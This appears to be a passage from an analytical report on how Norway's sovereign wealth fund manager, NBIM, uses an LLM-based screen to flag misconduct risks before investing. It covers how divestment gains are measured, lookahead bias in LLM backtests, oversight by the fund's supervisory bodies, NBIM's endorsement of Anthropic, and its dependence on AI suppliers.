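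Norway is still debating how far these standards should bind the fund. The trade union confederation LO commissioned *Responsible Asset Management of Norway's "Oil Fund"* (Grova, 2026), a report on how the fund could invest in line with the UN Guiding Principles. Grova is a former member of the secretariat for the UN mandate that promotes those principles. In 2025, parliament voted against making the UN and OECD standards a basis for the Council on Ethics' work, though the fund's own responsible investment policy refers to them (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*).

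A quiet sale also keeps the finding from the public. NBIM's annual report gives the topic and the number of companies, but no names. Its year-end list of holdings doesn't show companies whose shares the fund bought and sold within the year. The Council on Ethics monitors companies that the fund owns, so it has little reason to keep examining one that NBIM has sold. If the entry screen improves, NBIM may sell more companies before the Council gets to them, and the public will learn less about why.

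Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* criticises the committee's proposals rather than the AI screen, but it raises a similar complaint about secrecy. Amnesty objects that the Council could keep some of its assessments confidential, and that the fund might stay invested in some companies despite serious human rights risks, even after talks had failed. John Peder Egenæs, who heads Amnesty in Norway, said that other investors and companies pay attention when the fund changes its criteria. If he is right, a public exclusion can affect many companies besides the one the fund sells, and a quiet sale would not have that effect.

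The publicity can also be a burden. Stoltenberg told Fouche, a Reuters journalist, "It is not just about divesting, one must publish a reason," and said this created dilemmas. Publishing a reason for divesting from one of the largest US companies could cause a diplomatic problem. If the company is small, publishing the reason before the fund has finished selling would lower the price it gets.

NBIM defends itself by pointing to its financial mandate and limited power. Its 2025 report describes "one mission", to generate long-term financial returns, and stresses that the fund is a minority shareholder that cannot tell companies how to run their operations. The mandate supports this defence because it requires responsible management only within the fund's financial aim, as parliament's finance committee restated in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Statens pensjonsfond 2026* (2026).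 Norges Bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, has acknowledged that the fund faces conflicting expectations at home and abroad, according to Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* (2026).

This is a good reason not to expect NBIM to fix the cannery. With 1.5 percent of the shares, it can't order anyone to repay the fees, and it has far too few staff to hold a dialogue with every small company it has doubts about. The argument is weaker as a reason to say nothing. Once the sale was complete, NBIM could send the company a letter explaining it, leaving out anything that might expose a worker who had spoken to the newspaper. It could also pass its file to the Council on Ethics and, where the evidence was strong, publish the names of companies a year or two after selling their shares. None of this requires control of the company, and it would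 cost little compared with the sale.

Checking companies before buying them would avoid part of the dispute. Den norske Helsingforskomité's *Innspill til utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket* (2026), the Norwegian Helsinki Committee's submission to the Gjedrem committee, argued that the fund mainly needed enough capacity to uncover abuses before it invests. The entry screen comes a day too late to do this. Even after an earlier search, NBIM would have to decide whom to tell about the passports.

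## Measuring whether selling early avoided losses

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) publishes the effect of all its risk-based divestments on the fund's equity return. These divestments lowered the return by 0.04 percentage points in 2025, but since 2012 they have raised the cumulative return by 0.68 percentage points, or 12 billion kroner. The figures may include sales prompted by AI, but NBIM does not report those separately.

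### What the published returns add up to

NBIM also gives the gain since 2012 as 0.01 points a year. That looks like a mistake, because 0.68 divided by 14 years is almost 0.05, but compounding explains it. Suppose the fund's shares would have returned 11 percent a year without the divestments. Then 100 kroner invested at the start of 2012 would have grown to 431.04 kroner by the end of 2025. A cumulative gain of 0.68 points makes that 431.72 kroner, or 68 øre more. The extra yearly return x that produces this gain solves:

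(1.11 + x)^14 − 1.11^14 = 0.0068

The gain is about 0.0125 percentage points a year, which rounds to 0.01. Each year's gain also earns returns in later years, so the cumulative gain is much larger than 14 times the yearly one. The 11 percent is an assumption, but 10 or 12 percent would give the same rounded result.

The loss in 2025 was large by comparison. The fund's shares were worth about 15 trillion kroner at the end of the year, so 0.04 points is roughly 6 billion kroner, half the total gain since 2012. The result can therefore change a lot in one year, and if 0.04 points in either direction is normal, luck alone could easily produce a 14-year average of 0.01 points. The loss doesn't show that the 58 decisions made in 2025 were bad, because the figure appears to cover all the companies NBIM has stayed out of since 2012.

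Most of the gain also comes from divestments linked to climate change, which usually require only ordinary business data rather than the discovery of hidden misconduct. These account for 0.36 of the 0.68 points. Divestments linked to human rights account for 0.15, and all others, including those linked to corruption, account for the remaining 0.17.

The record of ethical exclusions is more relevant. Norges Bank Investment Management calculates that excluding companies for their conduct has raised the benchmark index's cumulative return by about 1.10 percentage points since 2006, with exclusions for severe environmental damage contributing most. Excluding companies for their products, mainly weapons, has lowered it by about 3.51 percentage points. The conduct figure gives some support to the idea that badly behaved companies make poor investments, but it too is only 0.01 percentage points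 a year.

### The two companies in the report

NBIM describes two successful decisions in more detail. Its decision not to buy a small agricultural producer, described earlier, earned the fund 52 million kroner in 2025. NBIM also sold its shares in a steel producer in 2018, after finding signs of systematic failures in safety and environmental compliance. Dozens of workers had been injured in one incident at the company. By 2025 the sale had earned the fund 115 million kroner.

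NBIM doesn't credit AI with either decision, and it sold the steel producer seven years before it deployed the entry screen. The two cases also aren't typical. The average across NBIM's 633 divestment decisions is 19 million kroner (12 billion divided by 633), and NBIM naturally chose examples that had worked.

The steel case shows why the length of a test matters. For the first few years after the sale, the shares moved with the market and then did slightly better, falling behind only later, so the sale would have looked like a small mistake in an early review. NBIM says it accepts temporary underperformance if it expects a risk to take time to materialise. That is reasonable for a long-term investor, but without a deadline, NBIM could describe any losing sale as one whose risk has not materialised yet. A fund should decide at the time of the sale when it will judge the result, for example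 after six months, two years and five years.

### What a fair test would need

A test of the entry screen should start with a log that nobody can change afterwards. For each flag, the system would record the time, the evidence, the share price and the reviewer's decision. Without the log, an analyst looking back at a share that collapsed may sincerely remember being worried about it all along.

The log has to cover every flagged company, including those whose shares rose after NBIM sold them, those that reviewers cleared, and those that NBIM kept despite a confirmed problem. If the cleared companies later do as badly as the ones NBIM sold, the reviewers aren't helping to choose which shares to sell.

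The fund also needs companies to compare them with. NBIM used two control groups in its study of climate dialogues. One contained companies matched on industry, size and emissions, and the other contained high emitters that had just missed its threshold for a dialogue. For the entry screen, NBIM could match each flagged company with a few unflagged companies of similar size from the same country and industry that entered the portfolio in the same quarter. A second group could contain companies with allegations just below the threshold for a flag. NBIM has not reported any such comparison for its AI tools.

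To show that it sold early, the fund must also fix the date on which the news became widely known. It could use the date of the first data vendor alert or the first report by an international news agency, whichever comes sooner. Suppose the fund sells its shares in the Thai food producer in March, a news agency reports on the passports in June, and the share price drops that day. This would be good evidence that the screen works. If the price drops in April because the pineapple harvest has failed, the fund has still avoided a loss, but one unrelated to the risk that the screen flagged. If no agency ever reports the story, the test should still include the case, with whatever return the shares earned.

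Even when the screen leads NBIM to sell before a loss, its benefit is only the part of the loss that NBIM would not have avoided through its daily news monitoring alone.

One year of flags is unlikely to show whether selling early avoided losses. Suppose a small company's return typically differs from the market's by 25 percentage points over six months. With 25 unrelated sales, the average result would typically be off by 5 points through chance alone, so an average avoided loss of 5 points could easily be luck. Cutting this error to 2.5 points would take about 100 sales, and NBIM's "multiple instances" are probably far fewer.

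### Calculating the loss avoided

The usual measure for such a test is the abnormal return, a share's return minus the return expected from the market's movement:

abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α (alpha) is its usual return when the market doesn't move. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026), in *Signalling ESG Misconduct*, estimates both from 250 trading days that end 50 trading days before the news, so that the reaction to the news doesn't affect the estimates. A newly listed company doesn't have 250 days of prices, and the simplest solution is to set α to 0 and β to 1, which means subtracting the market's return from the share's.

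In a hypothetical example, the fund sells a holding worth 80 million kroner after its AI system flags the company. The shares then fall by 30 percent while the market rises by 2 percent, so the abnormal return is −32 percent. If the fund put the money into the rest of the market, it is 25.6 million kroner better off. But it also sells three other holdings of the same size because of false alarms, and each of these then beats the market by 8 percent.

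| Item | Calculation | Effect, million kroner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 32% of 80 million | +25.6 |
| Three false alarms | 8% of 240 million | −19.2 |
| Trading costs | 0.5% of 320 million | −1.6 |
| Net gain | | +4.8 |

Reporting only the first sale would make the gain look more than five times as large as it was. The net gain is also fragile. It would have been zero if the three sound companies had beaten the market by 10 percent instead of 8, or if trading had cost 2 percent, as in the earlier example of the Thai food producer. If daily monitoring would have led the fund to sell the bad company anyway after the first 12 points of its 32-point fall, the AI would have saved only 9.6 million kroner on that company, and the four sales together would have lost 11.2 million.

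The example overstates the cost of most false alarms. A sound company that the fund sells by mistake should, on average, do about as well as the market, so the fund should usually lose little more than the cost of trading. False alarms become expensive when the false story has already pushed the price down, because the fund then sells just before the shares recover.

The right comparison also depends on what is being measured. To judge whether the screen picks the right companies, a small Thai company's shares should be compared with those of other small Thai companies. Otherwise, a fall in the whole Thai market would look like a success for the screen. To measure how much money the fund saved by selling, the shares should be compared with whatever it bought with the proceeds.

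A gain of 4.8 million kroner is about one krone for every 4.4 million in the fund, which is worth about 21 trillion kroner. The gain would be too small to notice in the fund's return, but at about half a million dollars, it would far exceed the yearly running costs assumed earlier for the screen.

### How quickly prices react to misconduct

Selling early avoids losses only if prices are slow to reflect bad news. *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* (Glossner, 2021) provides the best evidence that they are, using more than 80,000 news reports from RepRisk about incidents at listed US companies between 2007 and 2017. A portfolio of companies with many past incidents lagged the US stock market by about 3.5 percent a year, and a similar European portfolio lagged by 2.5 percent. Analysts had overestimated these companies' earnings, and investors had underestimated the chance of new incidents.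 Together, these errors explained about three-fifths of the shortfall.

The effect was stronger at companies that were hard to value or received little attention from investors, which fits NBIM's view that its tools are most useful for small companies. But Glossner studied companies with long records of trouble, while the entry screen may flag a company for a single article. He also could not rule out other explanations. For instance, a company that expects hard times might spend less on safety, so the incidents would result from its problems rather than cause them.

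Derrien, Krueger and colleagues (2022), in *ESG news, future cash flows, and firm value*, examined how misconduct affects expected profits, using 76,541 incidents at 8,054 companies in 45 countries or regions. In a month when a company had at least one incident in that month or the previous six, analysts cut their forecasts of its earnings by about 0.11 percent for one year ahead and 0.15 percent for three years ahead, and its monthly share return was 0.167 percentage points lower. If the lower return continued for all seven months, the total would be about 1.2 percent. However, the monthly figure combines the first reaction with any later decline, so we can't tell from it how long an investor has to sell.

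The analysts mostly expected lower sales rather than higher costs, and they expected the damage to last. By contrast, after other bad corporate news, such as a credit downgrade, they typically cut their near-term forecasts more than their distant ones. Actual earnings and sales also fell after the incidents, according to a summary by Yao, one of the four researchers. These findings support estimating the financial cost of a flagged risk mainly from the sales at risk.

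Many incidents barely affect the share price, though. Serafeim and Yoon (2022), in *Which Corporate ESG News Does the Market React To?*, analysed 109,014 company-days at 3,109 companies. Prices reacted only to news that was financially important for the company's industry, and more to good news than to bad. When at least three articles reported important good news, shares rose an average of 0.60 percent on the day, according to an earlier summary of the research. Prices also reacted only to the part of the news that the company's ESG ratings had not predicted. An accurate flag may therefore be of no use to a seller if it only confirms what investors already suspected.

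The newer study by Muktadir-Al-Mukit shows how much depends on where a story appears. It covers 44,859 incidents at 2,309 listed US companies between 2007 and 2020. The table gives the average abnormal return, added up over three and seven trading days around the news:

| News | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | −0.08% | −0.12% |
| Reported only by less influential sources | −0.004% | −0.03% |
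| Reported by more influential sources | −0.14% | −0.19% |
| More severe, and reported by more influential sources | −0.18% | −0.22% |

The result for less influential sources is indistinguishable from zero. Investors may have overlooked these stories, in which case a fund that finds them has time to sell. Or investors may have read them and concluded, correctly, that they didn't matter. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would have to follow the stories for months and see how share prices moved when larger outlets picked some of them up.

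The average falls are also smaller than the cost of trading. On a holding of 80 million kroner, avoiding a fall of 0.12 percent saves 96,000 kroner, while selling at a cost of 0.5 percent costs 400,000 kroner. A fund that sold after every incident would lose money, even if every story were true. The screen can save money only if it finds the few cases that end in a very large fall.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit cites an earlier finding that Union Carbide's shares lost 31.5 percent after gas leaked from its plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 and killed thousands of people. Two years before the leak, a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had warned about the plant's safety in a small Hindi weekly. An LLM could have found that kind of article on the first day an investor held the shares. But an investor who sold in 1982 would have had to stay out of the stock for two years to avoid the loss, and most such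 warnings aren't followed by a disaster.

Other investors sometimes seem to sell first. *Market Perceptions of ESG Reputational Risk in the US Pharmaceutical Industry* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,720 incidents between 2007 and 2023. Abnormal share returns averaged −0.38 percent over the 20 trading days before the recorded news date and −0.20 percent on the day itself. The paper suggests that investors anticipated the news or that it leaked. Alternatively, a smaller outlet may have published the story before the date in the database.

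A few large falls account for the average here too. In the median case, the shares did 0.13 percent better than expected over those 20 days, but in the worst 5 percent of cases they did at least 17 percent worse. Akyildirim and colleagues, unlike Muktadir-Al-Mukit, found that neither the influence of the source nor the severity of the incident made a significant difference. The disagreement may come from the industry, since a drug company's incidents can attract regulators' attention wherever the story first appears.

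There is also evidence that investors overreact to negative sustainability news. Mirova summarises a study of 84,835 news items about 13,327 stocks, in which shares lost an average of 0.75 percent on the day of such news, then recovered some of the loss. A test that stopped after three days would overstate how much an early seller had saved. This is another reason to judge each sale over several periods, and perhaps to buy some shares back.

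The research makes NBIM's claim plausible for some companies but doesn't test it. Four of these studies rely on RepRisk, so they measure reactions to stories that a data vendor has already found, not to those that vendors have missed. The studies by Muktadir-Al-Mukit and by Akyildirim and colleagues also cover only the United States, where far more analysts and journalists follow each company than in most emerging markets.

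### Why backtests of LLMs mislead

A builder who doesn't want to wait years for results could run the screen on past news, which is called a backtest. The builder gives the system only the news that existed in, say, 2019, has it choose companies to sell, and checks what happened to their shares. With an LLM, this test can mislead because the model may have learned the outcome in training. If a builder gives a current model an early article about Wirecard and asks whether the accounts look suspicious, a "yes" proves little, since the model was almost certainly trained on reports of the company's collapse.

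Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found a way to measure the problem. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They then read off the probability that the model gave to each answer and added up the first two:

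lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

The value ranges from near 0, when the model recalls nothing about the outcome, to near 1, when it is confident of the outcome. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 without seeing any news. The day before, Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318 percent. A backtest that gave the model the loan announcement and asked for a forecast would have counted this recall as a successful prediction.

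The average propensity was well above zero for the years in the model's training data and fell to almost zero after the data ended in December 2023. To test whether this memory affects forecasts, Gao and colleagues had the model judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company. Its judgements predicted the next day's return better where the propensity was high. A typical increase in the propensity (one standard deviation) made the model's signal about 32 percent stronger. This effect disappeared in 2024.

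In other research, the exaggeration ranges from small to very large. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before each test date with versions also trained on later text. Training on later text raised the return of a portfolio built on one model's signals from 0.283 to 0.330 percent. For another model, the return rose from 0.059 to 0.097 percent, an increase of almost two-thirds. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports a much larger effect for LLMs that trade by themselves. In one study, their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, fell by 51 to 62 percent once the test period went past the end of their training data.

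Telling the model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't solve this, according to the same survey. Hiding the company's name helps in some tests, but Gao and colleagues warn that subtler clues can remain. This is also impractical for much of an entry screen, because the system needs the name to search for news. A builder could still remove names before the LLM judges how serious an article is.

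The search can also reveal what happened later. A search engine used in 2026 may rank a 2019 article highly because the company later became notorious, and a newspaper may have added the outcome to the old page. A news archive that preserves each article as first published would avoid both problems. Lists of companies cause another problem if they leave out those that went bankrupt, because these are the most important ones for the screen to find. Using a list of the companies the fund owned at the time would avoid this.

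The cleanest backtest uses only events from after the model's training data ended. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that the knowledge of models released in 2026 actually ends three to six months before the dates their vendors give, so starting the test at the vendor's date should be safe. But this leaves only a few months of usable history for a new model, and *FINCOSMOS* (2026), which introduces a test for financial AI agents, cites evidence that short test periods exaggerate how well LLM strategies work. A short period is even less suitable for testing misconduct, because its effects can take years to reach the share price. The steel producer's shares took several years to fall behind, and a builder would have replaced the model many times by then.

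An older model allows a longer test, but the results are less informative about the screen a fund would use today. FINCOSMOS uses ordinary computer programs to check each agent's data and backtest, and fails any run that uses information from after the date the run is meant to represent. A fund could check its articles, company lists and prices in the same way, but these checks can't remove what the model learned in training.

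NBIM can do better than a backtest because its screen has been flagging companies since 2025, before anyone knew how those cases would end. If it kept the original assessments, it can now compare at least 11 months of share prices for every company it flagged in 2025.

### Whether the lead will last

Glossner expects that avoiding companies with many incidents will improve returns only while enough other investors neglect the information. LLMs make that information much cheaper to find. NBIM's team uses a commercial model that its competitors can also buy, and most of the sources are public. At the prices assumed earlier, a hedge fund could afford to search for news about thousands of companies every quarter. Data vendors are also adding languages and AI tools, and they will sell what they find to everyone.

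If more investors read articles like the Thai one on the day they appear, the price will more often have fallen by the time the fund buys. In those cases, the fund's flags will still be correct, but selling will not avoid a loss. The fund would still benefit from the other investors' work, because it would not have overpaid.

The fund's lead over other investors should last longest in small companies that few investors follow. Some of these companies trade in markets where it is difficult or expensive to bet against a share, so investors who don't already own it can't easily profit from bad news, and the price may stay too high for longer. But the fund has the least money at stake in small companies and needs the most time to sell their shares, which gives other investors a chance to catch up. The fund could save much more in large companies, but many analysts and journalists already follow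 them.

Similar models could also make false alarms more expensive. If several funds use the same LLM on the same sources, they may all misread the same article and sell their shares in an innocent company on the same day. The share price would drop and then recover, as in the overreaction that Mirova describes, and the funds would have sold near the bottom. A fund with careful reviewers would do better by holding its shares or even buying more. As searching gets cheaper, recognizing false alarms may become more valuable than being the first to flag a company.

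NBIM could use its own log to check whether its lead over other investors is shrinking. For each confirmed flag, it would compare the share's abnormal return between the first local article and the flag with its abnormal return after the flag. If, over time, more of the fall comes before the flag, other investors are selling earlier than NBIM, which would strengthen the case for searching for risks before buying the shares.

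## Who oversees the fund's use of AI

NBIM holds the records that would show whether the entry screen works, but readers of its annual report can't see them. Only someone with access to those records, or the power to demand access, can check the screen.

| Who | Role | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| NBIM's risk and compliance staff | Check the work of the investment teams | Risk staff use the AI tools themselves |
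| Internal Audit | Checks NBIM's controls for Norges Bank's Executive Board | Works for the Board, not for the public |
| Executive Board | Answers for the fund's management and appoints NBIM's chief executive | Relies heavily on NBIM's own reports |
| Supervisory Council | Supervises Norges Bank on behalf of parliament, which appoints it | May not overrule the Board's judgement |
| Parliament's finance committee | Reviews the Supervisory Council's annual report and holds hearings | Depends on what the bank and the Supervisory Council tell it |

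The Norges Bank Supervisory Council's *Report for 2025* (2026) describes three lines of control at the bank. Department managers control their own work, specialists in risk, compliance and security check it, and Internal Audit is the third line. NBIM described the entry screen under risk monitoring, and its ESG risk team uses Claude every day, so some of the people in the second line who would normally question a new tool are its users. Compliance staff or Internal Audit could still test the screen, but NBIM has not said that either has.

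The Executive Board may not get enough detail to judge the tools. The Supervisory Council hired the consultancy Advisense to review how the Board governs IT. Advisense found the structure sound but considered NBIM's management reports not detailed enough for the Board to follow progress towards its strategic goals. It suggested that the Board consider using more numerical indicators and stating the benefits it expects from each initiative. The Board replied that NBIM would develop its reporting further and that it had no plans for a separate IT committee. Useful indicators for the entry screen would include its precision and the number of known cases it missed.

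### What the Supervisory Council found

The Supervisory Council's report has a short section on AI, which mostly repeats what the bank told the council. NBIM reports AI like any other operational risk, meaning a risk of loss from failures in its own processes and systems. It acknowledges that using AI in more processes creates new vulnerabilities, especially in data quality, development and dependence on outside companies. NBIM rates the overall risk as moderate but considers that rating very uncertain.

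Members of the Supervisory Council asked NBIM how it used AI, whether the fund was at the forefront, and what risk assessments it made. The council's Permanent Committee also requested a presentation on the subject at a seminar. The council concluded that the Board's control of the bank had been sound in 2025.

The section does not mention the entry screen. In February 2026, the Supervisory Council discussed NBIM's responsible investment report, which contains the claim about early sales, but by its own account its members were concerned with other matters, including checks in conflict areas, the suspension of ethical exclusions and changes in American climate policy. The moderate risk rating doesn't help much in judging how well the screen works, because a screen could run securely, leak no data and still miss half the bad companies.

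The Supervisory Council could examine the screen. It cannot review the Board's use of discretion, so it could not rule on whether NBIM should have sold a particular company. But it can review the processes and documents behind a decision, so it could compare NBIM's "multiple instances" with the records of flags and sales. For a review of climate risk, the Council hired the consultancy Deloitte, which found that NBIM had made only limited use of risk-based divestments on climate grounds. Consultants could also review the AI flags in confidence and publish only the totals, so that no company is named.

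The Supervisory Council depends on Norges Bank to explain what NBIM can do. In 2024 the council reviewed the fund's investments in Israel and concluded that the bank was following its mandate. In 2025 it asked why nobody had told it during that review how much freedom NBIM apparently had to make risk-based divestments, which are NBIM's main tool for acting on a serious AI flag. The bank answered that its actions after 1 August 2025 were within the existing rules, but admitted that it could have communicated more clearly.

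### What parliament added

Parliament's finance committee repeated the point about new vulnerabilities on 28 May 2026, in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Norges Banks representantskap* (2026). The committee was summarizing the Supervisory Council's report, so this isn't a separate finding. In its own remarks, the committee noted only that the Council had followed up the risks and governance of AI.

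In that document, the committee, which has members from nine parties, stressed that NBIM's freedom to make risk-based divestments is important, particularly while the interim ethical guidelines apply. It did not mention the entry screen. At a hearing three weeks earlier, Tangen had told the committee about the fund's monitoring of all its companies.

The committee also welcomed the Supervisory Council's plan to review external managers and outsourcing in 2026, with a focus on third-party risk. This review could come closer to examining the entry screen than any oversight so far, because external managers buy many of the small companies for which the screen should be most useful, and the suppliers of NBIM's LLMs are third parties. But the council has not said that the review will include AI suppliers. The council normally reports to parliament in the spring, so the findings will probably appear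 in 2027.

A journalist could also ask NBIM for the number of flags and sales under Norway's Freedom of Information Act. The bank has to weigh public access against its "business affairs", and it has promised to explain to the Supervisory Council how it interprets that term. If it does so broadly, it could keep even the totals secret.

### The Anthropic endorsement

NBIM's public praise for Anthropic, one of its suppliers, is another reason to want an outside check. On Anthropic's marketing page *Transform financial services with Claude*, Tangen calls Claude "indispensable" and says it has "fundamentally transformed" work at NBIM. He puts the productivity gain at about 20 percent, "equivalent to 213,000 hours". Anthropic also used his statement in the press release for its finance product, according to The DESK's *Roster of finance heavyweights welcomes Claude Finance with acclaim*.

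When the Norwegian newspaper Morgenbladet asked about the endorsement in April 2026, NBIM's head of communications, Line Aaltvedt, admitted that NBIM had not considered Anthropic's request carefully enough and should have refused it (Nordseth, 2026, *Oljefondsjefen stilte opp for AI-reklame*).

Hans Petter Graver, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told Morgenbladet that Tangen risked disqualifying the fund from later decisions on buying AI services, and that people could see the endorsement as a breach of the ban on treating suppliers unequally. If NBIM later chose Anthropic over a competitor, the competitor could argue that the fund's chief executive had already taken sides. Under Norwegian administrative law, a manager's conflict of interest can also disqualify their direct subordinates, which may be why Graver spoke of the fund and not just of Tangen.

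Nordseth reports NBIM's admission that it should have refused, but no answer to Graver's point about later purchases. The admission doesn't settle how NBIM will choose its next supplier. NBIM could ask the Executive Board to approve large AI contracts. It could also keep the test results behind each choice so that an auditor can check them.

Besides Tangen's statement, NBIM helped with Anthropic's marketing in other ways. Kirkeberg, its head of AI, appeared in a webinar with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in May 2025, as did NBIM's head of service provider management, whose title suggests a role in dealing with suppliers (Anthropic's *Transforming the world's largest sovereign wealth fund with Agentic AI* (2025)). In a case study by Anthropic, Kirkeberg says, "Our institutional requirements inform their roadmap." A large customer may reasonably want that influence, but it gives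 NBIM another interest in the relationship going well.

The claim about early sales may still be true, and NBIM did not name Anthropic when making it. But an organisation that has publicly praised a product will find it harder to report that the product disappoints.

### Where the 213,000 hours came from

Neither NBIM nor Anthropic has published a method for the 213,000 hours. The figure is probably the 20 percent gain converted into hours, because the arithmetic fits. NBIM had 676 employees at the end of 2024:

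213,000 ÷ 0.20 = 1,065,000 hours

1,065,000 ÷ 676 ≈ 1,575 hours per employee

That is roughly a working year after holidays. NBIM may instead have counted only Claude's users. About 609 people working 1,750 hours a year would give the same total, and Anthropic's case study reports more than 600 active users. Either way, the 213,000 hours are not further evidence for the 20 percent.

Anthropic attributes the 20 percent to internal surveys in which staff reported saving more than 20 percent of their time each week "on AI-assisted tasks". If the 20 percent applies only to the time spent on those tasks, and they take up half the week, an employee saves 10 percent of the week. NBIM's total would then be about 106,500 hours.

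Staff had earlier reported a lower average gain of 15 percent, according to *Norway Wealth Fund is freezing hiring to focus on AI use* (Rogelberg, 2025). On the same basis, that would be about 160,000 hours. The gain may have grown as people learned to use the tools, or the surveys may have asked different questions.

The result also matches Tangen's target. King reports that he set the goal of a 20 percent productivity gain around 2023. Employees who know the chief executive's target may lean towards it when they estimate their own savings, even if they answer honestly.

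A saving of 20 percent would equal the work of about 135 of NBIM's 676 employees, yet it had 678 a year later. This doesn't show whether the saving was real, because the time may have gone into extra work, such as screening companies that nobody had time to check before. Tangen told Fortune that AI had cut the time needed to monitor companies' risks: "Before it could take days, now it takes minutes." That is plausible for gathering information, but he was describing speed rather than accuracy.

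NBIM could get a better estimate by giving similar tasks to two randomly chosen groups, one with AI and one without, and comparing their time and errors. For the entry screen, the time should include the hours reviewers spend on false alarms.

### The pressure on staff to use AI

Tangen has made AI use a condition of a career at NBIM. "If you don't use it, you will never be promoted," he told Bloomberg, according to Novyny.LIVE's *How Norway has changed the financial world with AI*. He estimated that 10 to 20 percent of employees had resisted, and thought they needed the tools most. At a staff meeting he told employees to "get on board or find a new place to work", according to a colleague's account in Top1000funds' *Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge*. He has also compared himself to a wasp that keeps irritating people about AI (*Attacking on all sides*).

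NBIM gave its staff support as well as instructions on using AI. Anthropic describes a two-week pilot that grew to more than 600 users within two months, with training for different roles. Fifty employees received extra training as "AI ambassadors" and met regularly to share what worked.

Tangen defends the policy partly on competitive grounds. He argues that organisations that don't start using AI now will never catch up, and he has called firms that ignore it "complete morons", as Cyprus Mail reports. He also wants to manage a growing fund without many more people. NBIM manages about $3 billion per employee, and in May 2025 Tangen told parliament that more use of technology, including AI, would let it scale back hiring, according to Semafor's *Norway's sovereign wealth fund turns to AI* (2025). But he has warned other companies against using AI only to cut jobs. In RTÉ's *Norway wealth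 fund CEO warns just using AI for job cuts*, he urges them to "lift everybody up" and says layoffs could provoke a backlash.

The argument about size is convincing for a task like the entry screen, since 700 people can't read the local press on 7,000 companies. It is a good reason to give all staff the tools and train them. Tying promotion to using the tools is riskier, because the screen depends on people being willing to reject its flags. An analyst who wants a promotion might hesitate to report that most of the flags are wrong, or that reading the newspapers herself would be quicker. NBIM could reduce this risk by rewarding staff for finding errors in the tools as well as for using them.

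The Supervisory Council also planned to review Norges Bank's whistleblowing scheme in 2026. The reasons it gave were unrelated to AI, but a safe way to report problems would also help with overseeing AI, particularly if a manager had promoted a tool that didn't work.

### Dependence on suppliers

The Executive Board told the Supervisory Council that NBIM controls, operates and develops its systems in-house as far as possible because of the growing cyber threat. This also lets NBIM change systems quickly and limits the number of outside companies involved. Over about three years, NBIM has replaced many IT consultants with its own staff.

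LLMs are an exception, because an investment manager can't realistically train a leading model itself. NBIM has reduced the risk by giving its staff OpenAI's GPT-5 as well as Claude. If Anthropic raised its prices or had a long outage, employees could presumably move much of their everyday work, such as summarising documents, to another model within days.

Replacing Claude would be harder where NBIM has built it into its systems. According to Anthropic, Claude connects to NBIM's data warehouse, and business analysts use Claude Code, a programming tool, to build their own software tools. Each of these may need new instructions and tests to work with a different model. A fund can make switching easier by storing its prompts, source lists and past flags in its own systems, and by rerunning its old test cases on a second supplier's model every few months. The second model could also recheck a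 sample of companies that the first had cleared.

This takes people who understand the models well enough to test them. NBIM is still recruiting for its AI group despite the limits on hiring. Only 12 of the 119 applicants were women, according to ABC Nyheter's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026).

### Whether the fund owns Anthropic shares

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock market listing ever, according to ABC Nyheter's *Historisk børsdebut for KI-giganten Anthropic* (2026). There is no public confirmation that the fund has bought any of its shares. NBIM's list of holdings at the end of 2026 should show whether the fund owned any then.

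The fund will probably own Anthropic shares eventually. Before the rocket company SpaceX went public, Tangen said that the fund follows global indices closely and would probably have to buy a little of the company, though the investment could lose money (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nicolai Tangen*). The same reasoning would apply to Anthropic once it enters the benchmark index. But Audun Myhra Bergwitz, an adviser at the campaign group Attac, asked the fund to think carefully before buying American AI companies that were about to list, because an AI bubble could burst (Gullestad (2026), in *Varsler at KI-bobla vil sprekke*).

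If the fund owns Anthropic shares, it will profit when its supplier does well. NBIM's spending on Claude is surely far too small to affect the share price, so owning the shares gives the fund little financial reason to keep buying the product. A public endorsement from Tangen would then be more awkward, because he would be promoting a company the fund had invested in.

NBIM would also have to run the entry screen on Anthropic on its first day in the portfolio. If the screen runs on Claude, which NBIM has not confirmed, Claude would be searching for misconduct by the company that made it. For that check, NBIM should use another supplier's model, preferably not one from a direct competitor of Anthropic.
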